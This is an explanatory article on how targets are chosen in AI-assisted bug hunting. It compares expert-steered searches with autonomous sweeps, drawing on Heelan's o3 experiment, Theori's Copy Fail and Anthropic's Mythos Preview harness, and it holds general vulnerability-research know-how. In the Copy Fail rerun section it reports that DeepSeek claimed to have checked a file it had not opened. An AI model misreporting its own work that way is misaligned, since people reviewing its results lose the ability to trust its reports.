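# Who chooses where to look: human-directed and autonomous target selection in AI-assisted bug hunting

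## Which choices come before a bug is found, and who can make them?

AI-assisted bug hunting is the use of language models to search software for security flaws, or vulnerabilities. A vulnerability lets an outsider make a program do something its owner did not mean to allow, such as handing over another user's files or running the outsider's own code. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. For decades people found zero-days by reading code or by building tools that search for flaws mechanically. According to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the published evidence, the first language-model systems that could plan a whole search themselves and find zero-days in real software appeared in 2024.

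Specialists sort vulnerabilities into bug classes. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory it set aside. In a use-after-free, it keeps using memory it has already freed. In a missing authorization check, it returns a record without checking whether the user is allowed to see it. The best-known automated search method is fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of random and mutated inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing doesn't require a theory of where the flaw lies, but it misses flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a missing authorization check.

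In this field, an agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop, reading files and running programs, until it signals that the task is done. The harness is the software that runs this loop, supplies the tools and can split the work among many copies of the model. In fuzzing, "harness" has a different meaning, a small program that feeds inputs to the code under test. A person starts the search with an operator prompt, which may give only a general instruction or may include a strong hint about where the flaw is.

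### The chain of choices

Before anyone finds a bug, a person or an AI system has to choose a project worth the effort, a component of that project, and a file or function within that component. They also have to choose a hypothesis, a testable idea about what might be wrong there, which can be as broad as a bug class or as narrow as a suspicion about how two components interact. These choices make up target selection. After that, they have to decide when to give up on a lead and which of the resulting reports to believe.

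Descriptions of the work start this chain at different points. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026), which describes using agents on operating systems, device drivers, firmware and web applications, starts with a target already chosen. Its workflow begins with reconnaissance, which identifies the target's parts and where outside input enters. Scoping then picks the components and bug classes to favour, followed by forming and verifying hypotheses. *Vulnerability Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from the research team at the vendor Snyk, starts a step earlier with ideation, in which the researcher decides which ecosystem, industry or project to examine. An agent could therefore complete every stage of the first workflow without having done the ideation in the second.

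The later choices determine how most of the budget is spent. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) covers 300 runs in which a small model, Qwen3.8-Flash, hunted for bugs in open-source projects, and a second model labelled how the time was spent. Checking a hypothesis used 11.1 times as much of the budget as forming one, and checking took 73.8% of the total. If the rest all went on forming hypotheses, the agents checked only about one in four. The choice of which ones to check is often invisible. Bajaj and colleagues warn that an agent may think of ten hypotheses and discard some without testing them, and that a discarded one could be critical.

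### One bug, three searches

Almanac is an invented open-source calendar server that schools and clinics run on their own machines. Users can share a calendar with a colleague, who can then export it through a private link. Almanac has one serious flaw, which is that a colleague's old export link keeps working after the owner withdraws the colleague's access.

A consultant finds this bug the traditional way. She picks Almanac because clinics depend on it and because a rival product she audited last year had trouble with sharing. She skips the login code, which other people have reviewed many times, and goes to the sharing component, then to the function that answers export requests. She suspects that the function checks permission only when it creates a link. She has allowed herself three days. On the second, she sets up two test accounts, withdraws access from one and opens its old link,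 and the calendar appears. She also suspected that strangers could see when a user is free or busy, but she dropped the idea after reading in the manual that Almanac publishes those hours on purpose.

Bug hunters commonly use their experience to decide what to look for. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023) quotes one practitioner who looks for the errors he made himself as a C and C++ programmer, and another who looks for vulnerabilities he has already seen and exploited elsewhere. Experience narrows the search before it starts, which makes it efficient but presumably also likely to miss kinds of bugs the searcher has never seen.

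When an agent does the job, its operator supplies a list of two thousand projects and asks where a flaw would do the most harm, and the model puts Almanac first. The agent reads the source code, lists the places where outside requests enter, and chooses to examine sharing and export. It writes down nine hypotheses and tests three. One of the three is the old link, which it confirms by starting its own copy of the server and running much the same two-account test. It then decides it is finished. It also mistakenly reports the free and busy hours as a leak, because nothing in the code marks them as public. Bajaj and colleagues saw this kind of mistake in web applications, where an agent reported that one user could reach another's data but missed that the application was designed to give both users access.

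In a third search, neither a person nor a model chooses where to look. A short script starts one agent for each of Almanac's 640 source files, giving every agent the same prompt but a different file to begin from. Run 212 begins at the export code and finds the flaw. This method also requires the other 639 runs and the work of sorting through their reports.

Almanac's maintainers receive the same bug report in all three cases. Nothing in it records who decided what.

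### Between directed and autonomous

A person, a model or a fixed rule can make each of the six choices, which gives 729 possible arrangements. The field has two common labels for these arrangements. A search is human-directed when a person chooses the code region, the hypothesis or both, and the model searches within that choice. It is fully autonomous when the agent chooses the regions and hypotheses within a given project, or chooses the project as well. Real searches tend to fall between the two.

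Bajaj and colleagues divided the work differently for each target. For XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, a person listed the modules of interest and the bug classes, a rule paired every module with every class, and the model looked for specific flaws within each pairing. For Windows drivers, agents first listed the places where a driver accepts input, and the researchers then suggested which of those places to concentrate on and which kinds of flaw to look for. For the Linux kernel, an agent picked out clusters of related functions and directed a fuzzer towards them.

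People always had some part in deciding which reports to believe. The agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications, each with a demonstration the agents had run themselves. Another round of agents halved the number of reports, and the researchers reviewed the rest by hand and still found many false positives.

A person can still shape the choice of target when a model makes it. Caleb Gross, a security researcher, argued at a conference in October 2025 that choosing what to examine is often the bottleneck, and that the field has relied on a few experienced people with good instincts. His tool has a model repeatedly rank small shuffled batches of candidates and keeps those that consistently rank high, because scoring each candidate separately bunches them at the top of the scale and comparing every pair takes too many model calls. It ranked about 2,700 popular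 software projects and then about 3,000 subsystems within the Linux kernel. But Gross wrote the criteria (wide use, security-sensitive work, untrusted input) and adjusted the prompt until the results resembled what he would have picked.

### Six levels of autonomy

Lbath and colleagues adapted a finer scale from the levels car engineers use for automated driving. Each level is based on how much of the task remains with the human.

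| Level | What the system does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Contributes nothing to the task | Everything |
| A1 | Advises | Performs every action |
| A2 | Carries out very specific steps | Specifies those steps |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole task | Prepares each target, or steps in when the agent gets stuck |
| A4 | Completes the task on a given target with no human intervention | Supplies the target |
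| A5 | Works across many targets over long periods, chooses its own work and recovers from its own failures | Nothing within the task |

In the Almanac case, a model that explains the export code to the consultant is at A1, and one that writes the exact test she describes is at A2. An agent is at A3 if she builds the test server and logs the agent back in when it locks itself out. An agent that is given Almanac's source code and finds the flaw without further help is at A4. Only an agent that chose Almanac itself from among many targets would be at A5.

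Lbath and colleagues rate each task on the scale separately (discovering a flaw, validating it, patching it, and validating the patch), so one system can hold different levels at once. A system earns a level only if most of its results are correct. Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower the level, because the raters use that check to measure correctness. The rating describes what a system has done on real software, not how its makers designed it.

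A search can therefore be rated A4, the top level, whether a person or the agent chooses the target. The rating is less clear for choices in the middle of the chain. Lbath and colleagues define discovery as reporting real weaknesses "without being pointed to a candidate", and by target they mean a codebase, a compiled program or a running service. Suppose the consultant gives an agent only Almanac's sharing component and tells it to look for authorization flaws. She hasn't named a candidate, so this could count as A4 on a narrow target. But she has also done much of the work, which could be called preparing the target, and that is A3. The definitions don't settle which rating applies, and many actual searches look like this one.

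Autonomy is also separate from skill. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which reproduces a coarser five-step scale from "tool" to "agent", treats autonomy as the degree to which a system acts without its user and capability as how well it performs. A model could be very good at recognising a flaw when given the right function, yet be unable to find that function reliably on its own.

### Is expert choice still scarce?

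Practitioners disagree about how much the early choices still matter. In *On LLMs and vulnerability research*, a practitioner who blogs as devansh thinks models have become exceptional at the work but still calls "find vulnerabilities in this repo" a terrible instruction, because the search space is practically infinite. Devansh says the result is totally different when the researcher gives the model a threat model (who might attack, and what they could touch) and points it at the dangerous code. On this view, the researcher's job shrinks to deciding which paths are worth investigating. Snyk's researcher likewise describes ideation as "the biggest moat for human researchers", and worries that someone who leaves the reading to a model never gets to know the codebase well enough to find its deepest flaws.

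Thomas and Erin Ptacek argue the opposite in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (March 2026). They say a shortage of elite attention has protected much of the world's software, because experts study browsers, which are valuable, and leave routers and printers alone. A frontier model already encodes the documented bug classes and much about how code fits together, doesn't get bored, and can often run a test to check whether an attack worked. They conclude that attackers no longer need to choose targets carefully, and that successful ones will target everything.

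Their main example is the "every file in turn" rule. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described to them a script that gives an agent the same request once for each source file in a project he picked, then passes each report to a fresh run for verification. The Ptaceks think changing the starting file keeps the runs from all converging on the same places. They put the pipeline's success rate at almost 100%, a figure they heard in conversation. That figure describes precision, the share of reported bugs that are real. It doesn't measure recall, the share of real bugs that the script reported, so it can't show that an expert's hint would have added nothing.

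The Ptaceks report disagreement from the best vulnerability researcher they know, who expects agents to produce working zero-days in nearly everything, but as variations on documented themes. Many techniques have never been written down, and it remains to be seen whether agents can rediscover them. *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition* (2026), a reply on jericho.blog, largely accepts this and adds that most hacking never needed such techniques. James Kettle, in *Can AI do novel security research?*, reports an autonomous system that invents new attack techniques, though he too considers some discoveries to be "beyond the autonomy horizon". The nonprofit ISRG asks the more practical question of how to reduce the number of vulnerabilities in a given body of code, and doubts that human researchers would now do this better than models.

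Some of this disagreement comes from people considering different kinds of bugs. For known bug classes in a single codebase, where a test gives a quick answer, the argument for sweeping everything looks strong. It weakens as checking takes more effort, because a sweep produces many hypotheses and somebody still has to choose which ones to pursue. Bajaj and colleagues ran into this with firmware, the software inside small devices. To test one set of suspicions, their agent asked them to buy a Bluetooth sniffer.

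## How have experts steered models to new bugs?

The best public accounts of expert steering concern two flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In both cases the finders published what they had told the model. Vulnerability researcher Sean Heelan described his in May 2025, and the security firm Theori announced the other, which it named Copy Fail, in April 2026. Humans directed both searches. Heelan named a bug class, while Theori's researcher pointed out a way that two parts of the kernel interact.

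### Heelan's benchmark

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) describes auditing ksmbd, a Linux kernel component that shares files over a network using the SMB protocol, as a break from building tools around language models. Working by hand, he found a use-after-free in the code that logs users in through Kerberos, an authentication system. When OpenAI then released its o3 model, he decided to test it on the Kerberos bug.

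Heelan first had to decide what code to show the model. He would ideally have included the whole repository, but models could read only so much at once and did worse as the input grew. ksmbd has a separate function, called a handler, for each kind of request a client can send. Heelan chose the handler that sets up a session and the functions it calls, directly or indirectly, up to three levels deep. He added the code that reads a request, picks the handler and closes the connection afterwards. Without that code, he reasoned, o3 would have to guess how the program had prepared its data and would raise more false alarms. The selected code came to about 3,300 lines, or 27,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read text.

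Heelan also wrote a short explanation of what ksmbd does and who might attack it, and told o3 to look for use-after-free bugs. His standing instructions, in the repository *o3_finds_cve-2025-37899*, tell the model to trace the path from the program's entry point to the suspected flaw, work out how an attacker would get past every condition on the way, and ask for any missing definition that matters. They also say that reporting nothing is better than reporting a false bug. Heelan hadn't run enough trials to know whether any of this helped, and he compared writing it to saying a prayer.

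o3 did not run as an agent in this experiment. It had no tools, so it couldn't open another file or run the program. Heelan's script sent the same request 100 times, and each time o3 read the packet once and answered.

o3 found the Kerberos bug in 8 of the 100 runs. In 66 it reported no bug, and Heelan counted 28 false positives. (Those add up to 102, a discrepancy he doesn't explain.) With the same packet, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug 3 times in 100 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did. So identical expert choices produced anything from no hits to eight, depending on the model that received them.

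The 8% figure also reflects some hindsight. Heelan wanted to give o3 code that an automated tool could plausibly assemble, so he expanded a whole handler instead of picking out suspicious functions. But he chose this handler because he knew it contained a bug, and he stopped at depth three because the relevant code went that deep. A tool without that knowledge would have to try several depths, or choose a generous one and include extra code. He measured how often o3 recognised the bug once somebody had given it the right code.

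### The bug he didn't know about

Heelan then made the problem harder by giving o3 the code for all of the handlers at once, about 9,000 lines in one file. With the connection code, the input came to about 12,000 lines, or about 100,000 tokens. He wanted to see whether a simple wrapper could give the model entire files instead of dividing them up. In another 100 runs, o3 found the Kerberos bug once.

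While reading the other reports, he found one describing another use-after-free, which he had never seen before, in the handler for logging off. SMB lets two connections share a session, so one could log off and free a record that the other was still using. This flaw became CVE-2025-37899.

For this bug, Heelan gave o3 the module, the bug class, the threat model and a large amount of code, without singling out any handler. o3 identified the handler, the record at risk and the interaction between two connections. Heelan then had to recognize that one report among many was both correct and new. He estimated the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

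His narrow experiment couldn't have led to this discovery, because the code he gave the model covered only the session-setup handler. The best hint for finding the known bug would have kept the model away from the unknown one. Any expert who points a model at one part of the code risks missing bugs elsewhere, and will rarely learn what was missed.

A commenter on Heelan's post objected that finding the new bug was no surprise because it closely resembled the old one. The objection has some merit, since both bugs involve freeing the same kind of user record too early and the instructions asked only for that class of bug. Heelan's hypothesis came from a bug he had just found, and it led the model to a similar one. It's much less clear that the same prompt would have led anyone to a missing permission check. The commenter also disputed that models reason at all. Heelan replied that he didn't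 need them to. He thinks of a model as something like a fuzzer that draws samples from a distribution, and he doesn't mind if 99% of the samples are nonsense as long as there is a good way to check them. In this experiment, he did the checking himself by reading the reports.

Heelan also learned from o3's report on the logoff handler that his proposed fix for the Kerberos bug was incomplete. He had overlooked the case of two connections sharing a session, a property he had used in an earlier bug. When he went back to the narrow runs, he found that some of o3's reports made the same mistake and others avoided it. He admitted that with so many false positives he might never have read those reports carefully enough to notice.

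### What it was worth to know the handler

Heelan's numbers can be used to estimate roughly how much reading his choices saved. Dividing the tokens o3 reads in one attempt by its chance of success gives the average number of tokens it reads for each time it finds the Kerberos bug.

| What o3 reads | Input tokens per attempt | Chance of a hit | Input tokens per expected hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right handler only | 27,000 | 8% | about 0.34 million |
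| Every handler, one at a time (20 assumed) | 540,000 | 8% | 6.75 million |
| Every handler at once | 100,000 | 1% | 10 million |

Reading only the right handler takes about 30 times fewer tokens per hit than reading all the handlers at once. The middle row is for a searcher who doesn't know which handler has the flaw. If ksmbd has 20 handlers, each making a packet the size of Heelan's, and o3 reads them all separately, each hit takes 6.75 million tokens, only a third fewer than reading everything together. Knowing where to look therefore accounts for a factor of 20 in the thirtyfold saving. The shorter context accounts for a factor of about 1.5, since models get worse as the input grows.

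Splitting the code gains so little because the packets overlap. Each includes the shared connection code and whatever helper functions the handlers have in common, so o3 reads 540,000 tokens in one pass through code that is only 100,000 tokens long without the repetition. The extra tokens offset most of the improvement in hit rate.

The factor of 20 is the number of places where the searcher would otherwise have to look, and it doesn't depend on any hit rate. It would be larger across a whole kernel and would fall to 1 in a program with one handler. The estimate slightly overstates the sweep's cost per bug, because the sweep also covers the logoff handler and could find a second bug there for the same money. If o3 found both bugs at the same rate, the sweep's cost per bug would halve.

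The comparison between the sweep and the single large packet is much shakier, because the large packet's 1% hit rate comes from one hit in 100 runs. If o3's true rate were 1%, another 100 runs would miss the bug entirely about 37% of the time. A standard 95% confidence interval puts the true rate between roughly 0.03% and 5.4%, which means anywhere from 400 million to 1.8 million tokens per hit. If the true rate were 4%, the large packet would use 2.5 million tokens per hit, far fewer than the sweep, yet 100 runs would still produce one hit or none about 9% of the time. Heelan's data don't show which of those two methods is better. They do support the value of knowing the handler, since even at 5.4% the large packet uses more than five times as many tokens per hit as the right handler alone.

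These figures leave out o3's output, which OpenAI also charges for. IBM, in a general article on AI and security, puts the cost of Heelan's hundred runs at about $116, without saying which hundred. That is $1.16 a run, although the same sentence prices a single run at a few dollars. Gross later built a tool called Slice to test whether a model given only the minimal relevant code would reach the same conclusion as an expert. He says it very reliably rediscovers the kernel use-after-free that Heelan wrote about, in a couple of minutes and for about three dollars a run. That is a large improvement on 8%, though Gross already knew the bug was there.

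The time spent checking false reports was probably always a larger expense than tokens. Heelan's narrow experiment produced 28 false reports and 8 correct ones, or 3.5 false reports per hit, while his wide one produced about 50 per hit. If a researcher needs 20 minutes to dismiss a false report, that takes 70 minutes per real bug in the narrow experiment and nearly 17 hours in the wide one. Running the model on each handler in turn also produces many false reports. With 20 handlers and 12.5 runs on each, it would take 250 runs to expect one hit on the Kerberos bug, and if every handler attracted false reports at the rate Heelan saw in the narrow experiment, those runs would produce 70 of them. Knowing the handler in advance therefore reduces checking time by about the same proportion as the token bill.

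Heelan concluded that o3 had a reasonable chance of solving, or helping to solve, a problem that fits in fewer than 10,000 lines of code. He thought this made experts more productive and wasn't about to replace them. Judging by his evidence, much of the expert's contribution was reducing the problem to that size.

### Copy Fail

In the Copy Fail case, the person's contribution was harder to describe as a choice of location. The flaw let any ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026), the account published by Theori's Xint Code team, traces the flaw to three changes that kernel developers made in 2011, 2015 and 2017. Each change was reasonable on its own, and nobody connected them for nearly a decade.

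Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Theori, had the starting idea. For an earlier Linux kernel hacking competition, he had mapped which parts of the kernel's cryptography code an ordinary program can reach. He realised that the splice system call, which moves data between files and other channels without copying it, can give this code direct references to the kernel's in-memory copies of files. He suspected that researchers had paid too little attention to where the memory this code handles comes from.

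Lee's colleagues had been running Xint Code, the firm's automated code-analysis product, on Android drivers and Apple's XNU kernel, and wanted to extend the work to Linux. They started with the cryptography subsystem partly because they already knew its internals.

Xint Code accepts an optional operator prompt, and Im prints the 33-word prompt used in the scan that found Copy Fail. It identifies the code as the Linux cryptography subsystem and tells the tool to "examine all codepaths reachable from userspace syscalls", meaning everything an ordinary program can trigger. It also offers "one key observation", that splice can deliver references to files the user can read but not write. Xint Code scanned the subsystem in about an hour and ranked Copy Fail as its most severe finding.

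The prompt doesn't name a bug class, file or function, or claim that anything is wrong. Lee's observation established that memory nobody should alter could enter the cryptography code, but Xint Code still had to search the subsystem for a routine that would alter it. *A New Paradigm for Vulnerability Analysis in Human-AI Collaboration*, a commentary from the Chinese security company Antiy, gives the subsystem's size as about 68,000 lines. Im says that only one standard routine of this type writes outside the area it should. The tool also had to connect that routine with the way the 2017 change had arranged the memory.

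So people chose the project, the component, the boundary to search along and a fact to reason from, while Xint Code chose the files and functions, formed the specific hypothesis and ranked the result. Im describes the product as built for this split, saying "a researcher identifies the attack surface, XC analyzes it". Theori's public wording about who found the bug varies. Xint's *Copy Fail* website has the label "found by Xint Code" at the top, but when it addresses whether AI found the bug, it answers "AI-assisted" and credits Lee with the starting insight.

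The Copy Fail account omits some figures that Heelan published. Im says that the scan found other high-severity flaws, including a second one that would let a user gain extra privileges, but doesn't give the total number of reports or how many were wrong, so the results can't be compared with Heelan's ratio of 1 to 50. Im also gives no price. Because Im describes only one scan, we can't tell how often Xint Code would find the bug with that prompt. Theori reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, and the fix went into the main kernel on 1 April, four weeks before the public announcement.

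Antiy argues that no AI could have produced Lee's hint, because a model that understood both mechanisms separately still couldn't relate them. It ran no experiment to support this. Antiy also includes in Lee's hypothesis the 2017 change that made the bug possible, but neither the operator prompt nor Im's description of Lee's suspicion mentions that change. If the tool worked out that connection itself, it did relate two distant pieces of kernel code, which weakens the claim that it could never have related the two mechanisms.

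### Would a sweep have found both?

One could instead argue that the hints only saved time and that a plain sweep of every file would have found both bugs. LWN, a news site covering Linux, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and related models, run with Nicholas Carlini's file-by-file script, can find flaws in real software without careful guidance, while older models can't.

Such a script could plausibly have found Heelan's bugs. Both handlers are in one file, and the wide experiment comes fairly close to what o3 would have done if a script had pointed it there. o3 found each bug about once in 100 runs, so a sweep would have needed something like 100 runs on every file, since nothing marks that one as special. That might be affordable for ksmbd, which is small, but for the whole kernel it would have been a very expensive way to find two bugs. However, o3 dates from the spring of 2025, and it was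 answering from a fixed packet. A newer model that can open other files and run tests might need only a pass or two. The expert's choice of handler would then be worth much less in absolute terms, even though the factor of 20 would still apply.

Copy Fail would be harder to sweep for because, according to Antiy, the relevant behaviour is spread over three source files. An agent that started in the cryptography routine might notice a write that looks untidy, but it would then have to discover elsewhere in the code that ordinary users can control which memory it writes to. Fuzzing doesn't help either, since the flaw causes no crash.

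However, the kernel's size alone wouldn't have kept the bug from being found. Antiy puts the Linux kernel at more than 30 million lines, about 440 times the size of the cryptography subsystem. If a scan took an hour for every 68,000 lines, covering the entire kernel would take about 440 hours, and a company could finish in less than a day by running 20 scans in parallel. Lee's choice of region therefore saved time and reduced the number of reports, but any argument that he was indispensable has to rest on the third sentence of the prompt. Testing that argument would require knowing how much less often the tool finds Copy Fail without that sentence, which Theori hasn't published.

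One rerun comes close to addressing the question but keeps the hint. In *DeepSeek + Claude Code Reproduce CVE‑2026‑31431 Linux ‘Copy Fail’ Privilege Escalation*, Black & White Path gave the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro the cryptography source and a prompt almost identical to Theori's, with twelve general auditing rules added. DeepSeek didn't find the flaw at first, or after a general request to look again. It found the flaw after two more rounds of pointed questions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was reviewing its answers. The whole process cost less than three dollars. Five other Chinese models stalled at the same step, where each assumed something about the contents of a piece of memory without checking it. The extra rules made DeepSeek's conclusions tidier but also led it to claim that it had checked a file it hadn't opened.

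This is weak evidence, from a condensed repost of a blog article with no repeated trials. Claude Code also knew the answer beforehand, because it and the blogger had studied Theori's account together. The blogger calls this guidance "open-book" and proposes, but didn't run, a control in which the reviewing model knows nothing about the bug. If the result holds up, Lee's observation wasn't enough for those models in an ordinary conversation. In that case, either Xint Code's underlying model was stronger, or the software around it provided the kind of follow-up question that Claude Code had to supply.

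Settling the matter would require running the same tool on the same version of the code, with the first two sentences of the prompt but not the third, enough times to measure a rate. Judging by the titles, no post on Xint's blog up to 3 November 2026 announces such a run. A fair test would now need an older model with no web access, because Theori published a full explanation of the bug in April and newer models may have been trained on it. *Needles and haystacks*, from the code-scanning company Semgrep, adds that finding a known vulnerability means little unless the tester also reports how many false positives came with it and whether the method works elsewhere.

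Theori may already have partial evidence of how much the hint mattered. The same one-hour scan reported other serious flaws in the cryptography code, and in April Theori was still keeping their details private while developers fixed them. If those flaws have nothing to do with splice, Xint Code found them without help from Lee's observation, and the hint looks more like a useful addition to a search that was already productive. If they are all variations on the same interaction, Lee's idea contributed much more than the 33 words suggest.

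## How do autonomous systems decide where to look?

Theori's researcher chose a subsystem and told his tool something about it. Operators of more autonomous systems supply only a project and a general request, so the code is usually divided up by a simple rule. The system might start a separate agent at each file, review the day's changes, or look for bugs similar to one already fixed. The model still makes many choices, but the rule determines which code it reads first and sometimes which code it reads at all.

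### The Mythos Preview harness

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that the company limited access to selected partners. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the harness they used to search open-source software with the model. They put the program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection, and start Claude Code with a paragraph that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The agent reads the code, guesses where bugs might be and runs the program to test its guesses. It then either reports that it found nothing or describes a bug and supplies a working demonstration.

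This prompt leaves the model to come up with every hypothesis, and many copies of one model tend to produce the same ones. Suppose a project has an obvious bug that 30% of runs find and a subtle one that 0.1% find. A thousand identical runs would produce about 300 reports of the obvious bug and, on average, one of the subtle bug. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask each agent to focus on a different file, which spreads out the search and lets them run many agents in parallel.

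The script that Carlini described to the Ptaceks assigned an agent to every file. To save money, the Mythos harness first has the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that parses raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. Agents start with the highest-rated files and work down the list, so an operator who stops early has spent the money on the most promising code.

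Suppose 40 of the 640 source files in Almanac, the invented calendar server, are rated 5. The export code would be among them because it answers outside requests and checks permissions, so an agent would reach it within 40 runs instead of on run 212. But suppose the bug were in a small helper file that stores who has access, and the model had rated that file 2. An agent that started at the export code might follow a function call into the helper. If none did, agents would go through several hundred other files first, and the operator might stop before they reached the helper.

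Agents can look beyond their starting file, and there is good evidence that they do. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a similar harness in which each agent looks for bugs in one target Firefox file. The harness found a 15-year-old bug that appears only when several rare conditions occur together in distant parts of the browser.

It is harder to say how much the rating saves, because Carlini and colleagues' description of the harness doesn't compare it with an unrated sweep. The rating also scores each file separately, and Gross found when he ranked projects that separate scores bunch together at the top. If 300 files get a 5, the rating doesn't show which of them to check first.

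After the search, another Mythos Preview agent checks whether the bug in each report is "real and interesting". Carlini and colleagues added this step to remove reports that are technically correct but describe minor problems that almost no user will encounter.

The team had a stronger way to confirm that most of the bugs they describe were real. They concentrated on memory errors, such as buffer overflows and use-after-frees, partly because a tool called AddressSanitizer detects them reliably when the program runs. They also chose memory errors because critical software is mostly written in languages prone to them, because the remaining ones are a good test now that experts have removed the easy ones, and because the team knew this kind of bug best. The model chose the files and the specific suspicions, but people had already chosen the main kind of flaw to look for.

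### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

Carlini and colleagues ran the harness about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, at a total cost of under $20,000. The most serious flaw they found was 27 years old and let an outsider crash any machine that answers connections. It was in the code that tracks which network data has arrived, and it combined two mistakes, one harmless by itself and the other normally unreachable. The runs also produced several dozen other findings.

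The run that found the flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. A fairer estimate divides the total cost of all the runs by the number of findings. If "several dozen" findings means about forty, each cost up to $500 before anyone had checked it.

It was also a single campaign, so, like Heelan's one hit in 100 runs, it is weak evidence of how often a repeat would find the same bug. The team's several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video library that people have fuzzed heavily for years, cost about $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw and several others.

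The results depend on the model as well as on the rule that assigns the code. In another test, Carlini and colleagues gave several models the same roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. Each model got one run per entry point. The older Claude Opus 4.6 caused a basic crash in 150 to 175 cases and a somewhat worse one in about 100, while Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of those two kinds. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, which the older model never did.

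The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that AISLE, a company with its own AI bug-hunting system, gave other models the code from Anthropic's published examples. All eight models it tried found a showcased flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system. On the OpenBSD flaw, one small open model reconstructed the whole problem in a single run, while another model's answer described the code as "robust to such scenarios". So a large part of Mythos Preview's contribution on the FreeBSD flaw was finding the right function, but starting in the right place was not always enough to detect the OpenBSD flaw.

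### How many of the reports were real?

Anthropic later had outsiders check a much larger set of reports. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on its programme for securing widely used software, says that by 22 May 2026 Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical.

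That is strong evidence that the harness does more than generate plausible text, but the figure covers only the reports that people had checked. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that Echo, a software supply chain company, cautioned that these were unlikely to be a random sample. If only half of the other 4,450 high or critical reports held up, the overall rate would be about 61%. Like the success rate that the Ptaceks quoted, the reported figure measures precision, not recall.

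The model was worse at rating a bug's severity than at telling whether the bug was real. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that hired experts had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. By the time 27 of the bugs had their own CVE numbers, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities, Help Net Security counted 14 whose severity differed from the model's rating. The model had overstated 13 of those. Only one of the eight bugs it rated "critical" kept that rating. The maintainers of a program called Temporal Server scored another at 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Facts like that depend on how people deploy the software, and an agent that reads source code can easily miss them.

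The share of reports that are real also depends on how many bugs are left. Suppose an agent finds half the flawed files in a project and falsely reports 1% of the sound ones. In a project with 1,000 files, 100 of them flawed, about 50 of its 59 reports would be real, or 85%. If only five files were flawed, the same agent would report two or three real bugs and about ten false ones, so only about 20% of its reports would be real.

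Something like this may have happened with curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*, an article in the Swedish trade outlet etn.se, reports that Mythos Preview brought five "confirmed" vulnerabilities to curl's maintainers, who rejected four and rated the fifth low severity. Curl had already cleared out two or three hundred bugs using AI tools from several companies. Five reports are too few to estimate a rate, but they are a reason to doubt that the 90.6% figure holds for code that other AI tools have already searched.

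### Starting from a change or a known bug

Google's Big Sleep chooses code by how recently it changed. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) describes how it searches V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. Once a day, Big Sleep gets a prompt to review new commits, the changes developers have just made, and to write a test that demonstrates any bug it finds. The developers' changes effectively determine which code it reviews each day, and the model decides what to suspect within them.

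This keeps the search small and catches mistakes before many people depend on the code. It would do little to find a flaw like the one in OpenBSD, which sat in code that nobody had reason to change. The mistake behind the FFmpeg flaw dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only when developers reorganised the code in 2010. A reviewer of the 2010 change would have had to know about an assumption in seven-year-old code. Copy Fail, which grew out of three separate changes, would have posed the same problem.

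File sweeps and commit reviews complement each other, since a sweep checks the existing code and reviews check later changes. Mozilla plans to scan patches as they land instead of going file by file, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026).

In variant analysis, the searcher starts from a known bug, or the change that fixed it, and looks for the same mistake elsewhere. Heelan came to his second bug in a similar way by accident, when a prompt shaped by one use-after-free led o3 to another. Bajaj and colleagues used the method deliberately on firmware. Their agent identified the open-source components in a device, looked up known flaws in those components, and checked whether the device still had them. Manufacturers often ship an old copy of a component and don't keep up with its fixes, so this kind of search is likely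 to find flaws.

They applied the same idea to rewritten software in their SafeLibs project, where agents translated 24 widely used C libraries into Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. The translating agents received a list of earlier non-memory bugs and instructions to avoid them. A second set of agents then searched the new libraries for those bugs, and a single pass found several per library on average. Past discoveries, most of them presumably made by people, supplied both the region to search and the hypothesis to test. This is why the method works so well, but it also limits the search to bugs that are already known.

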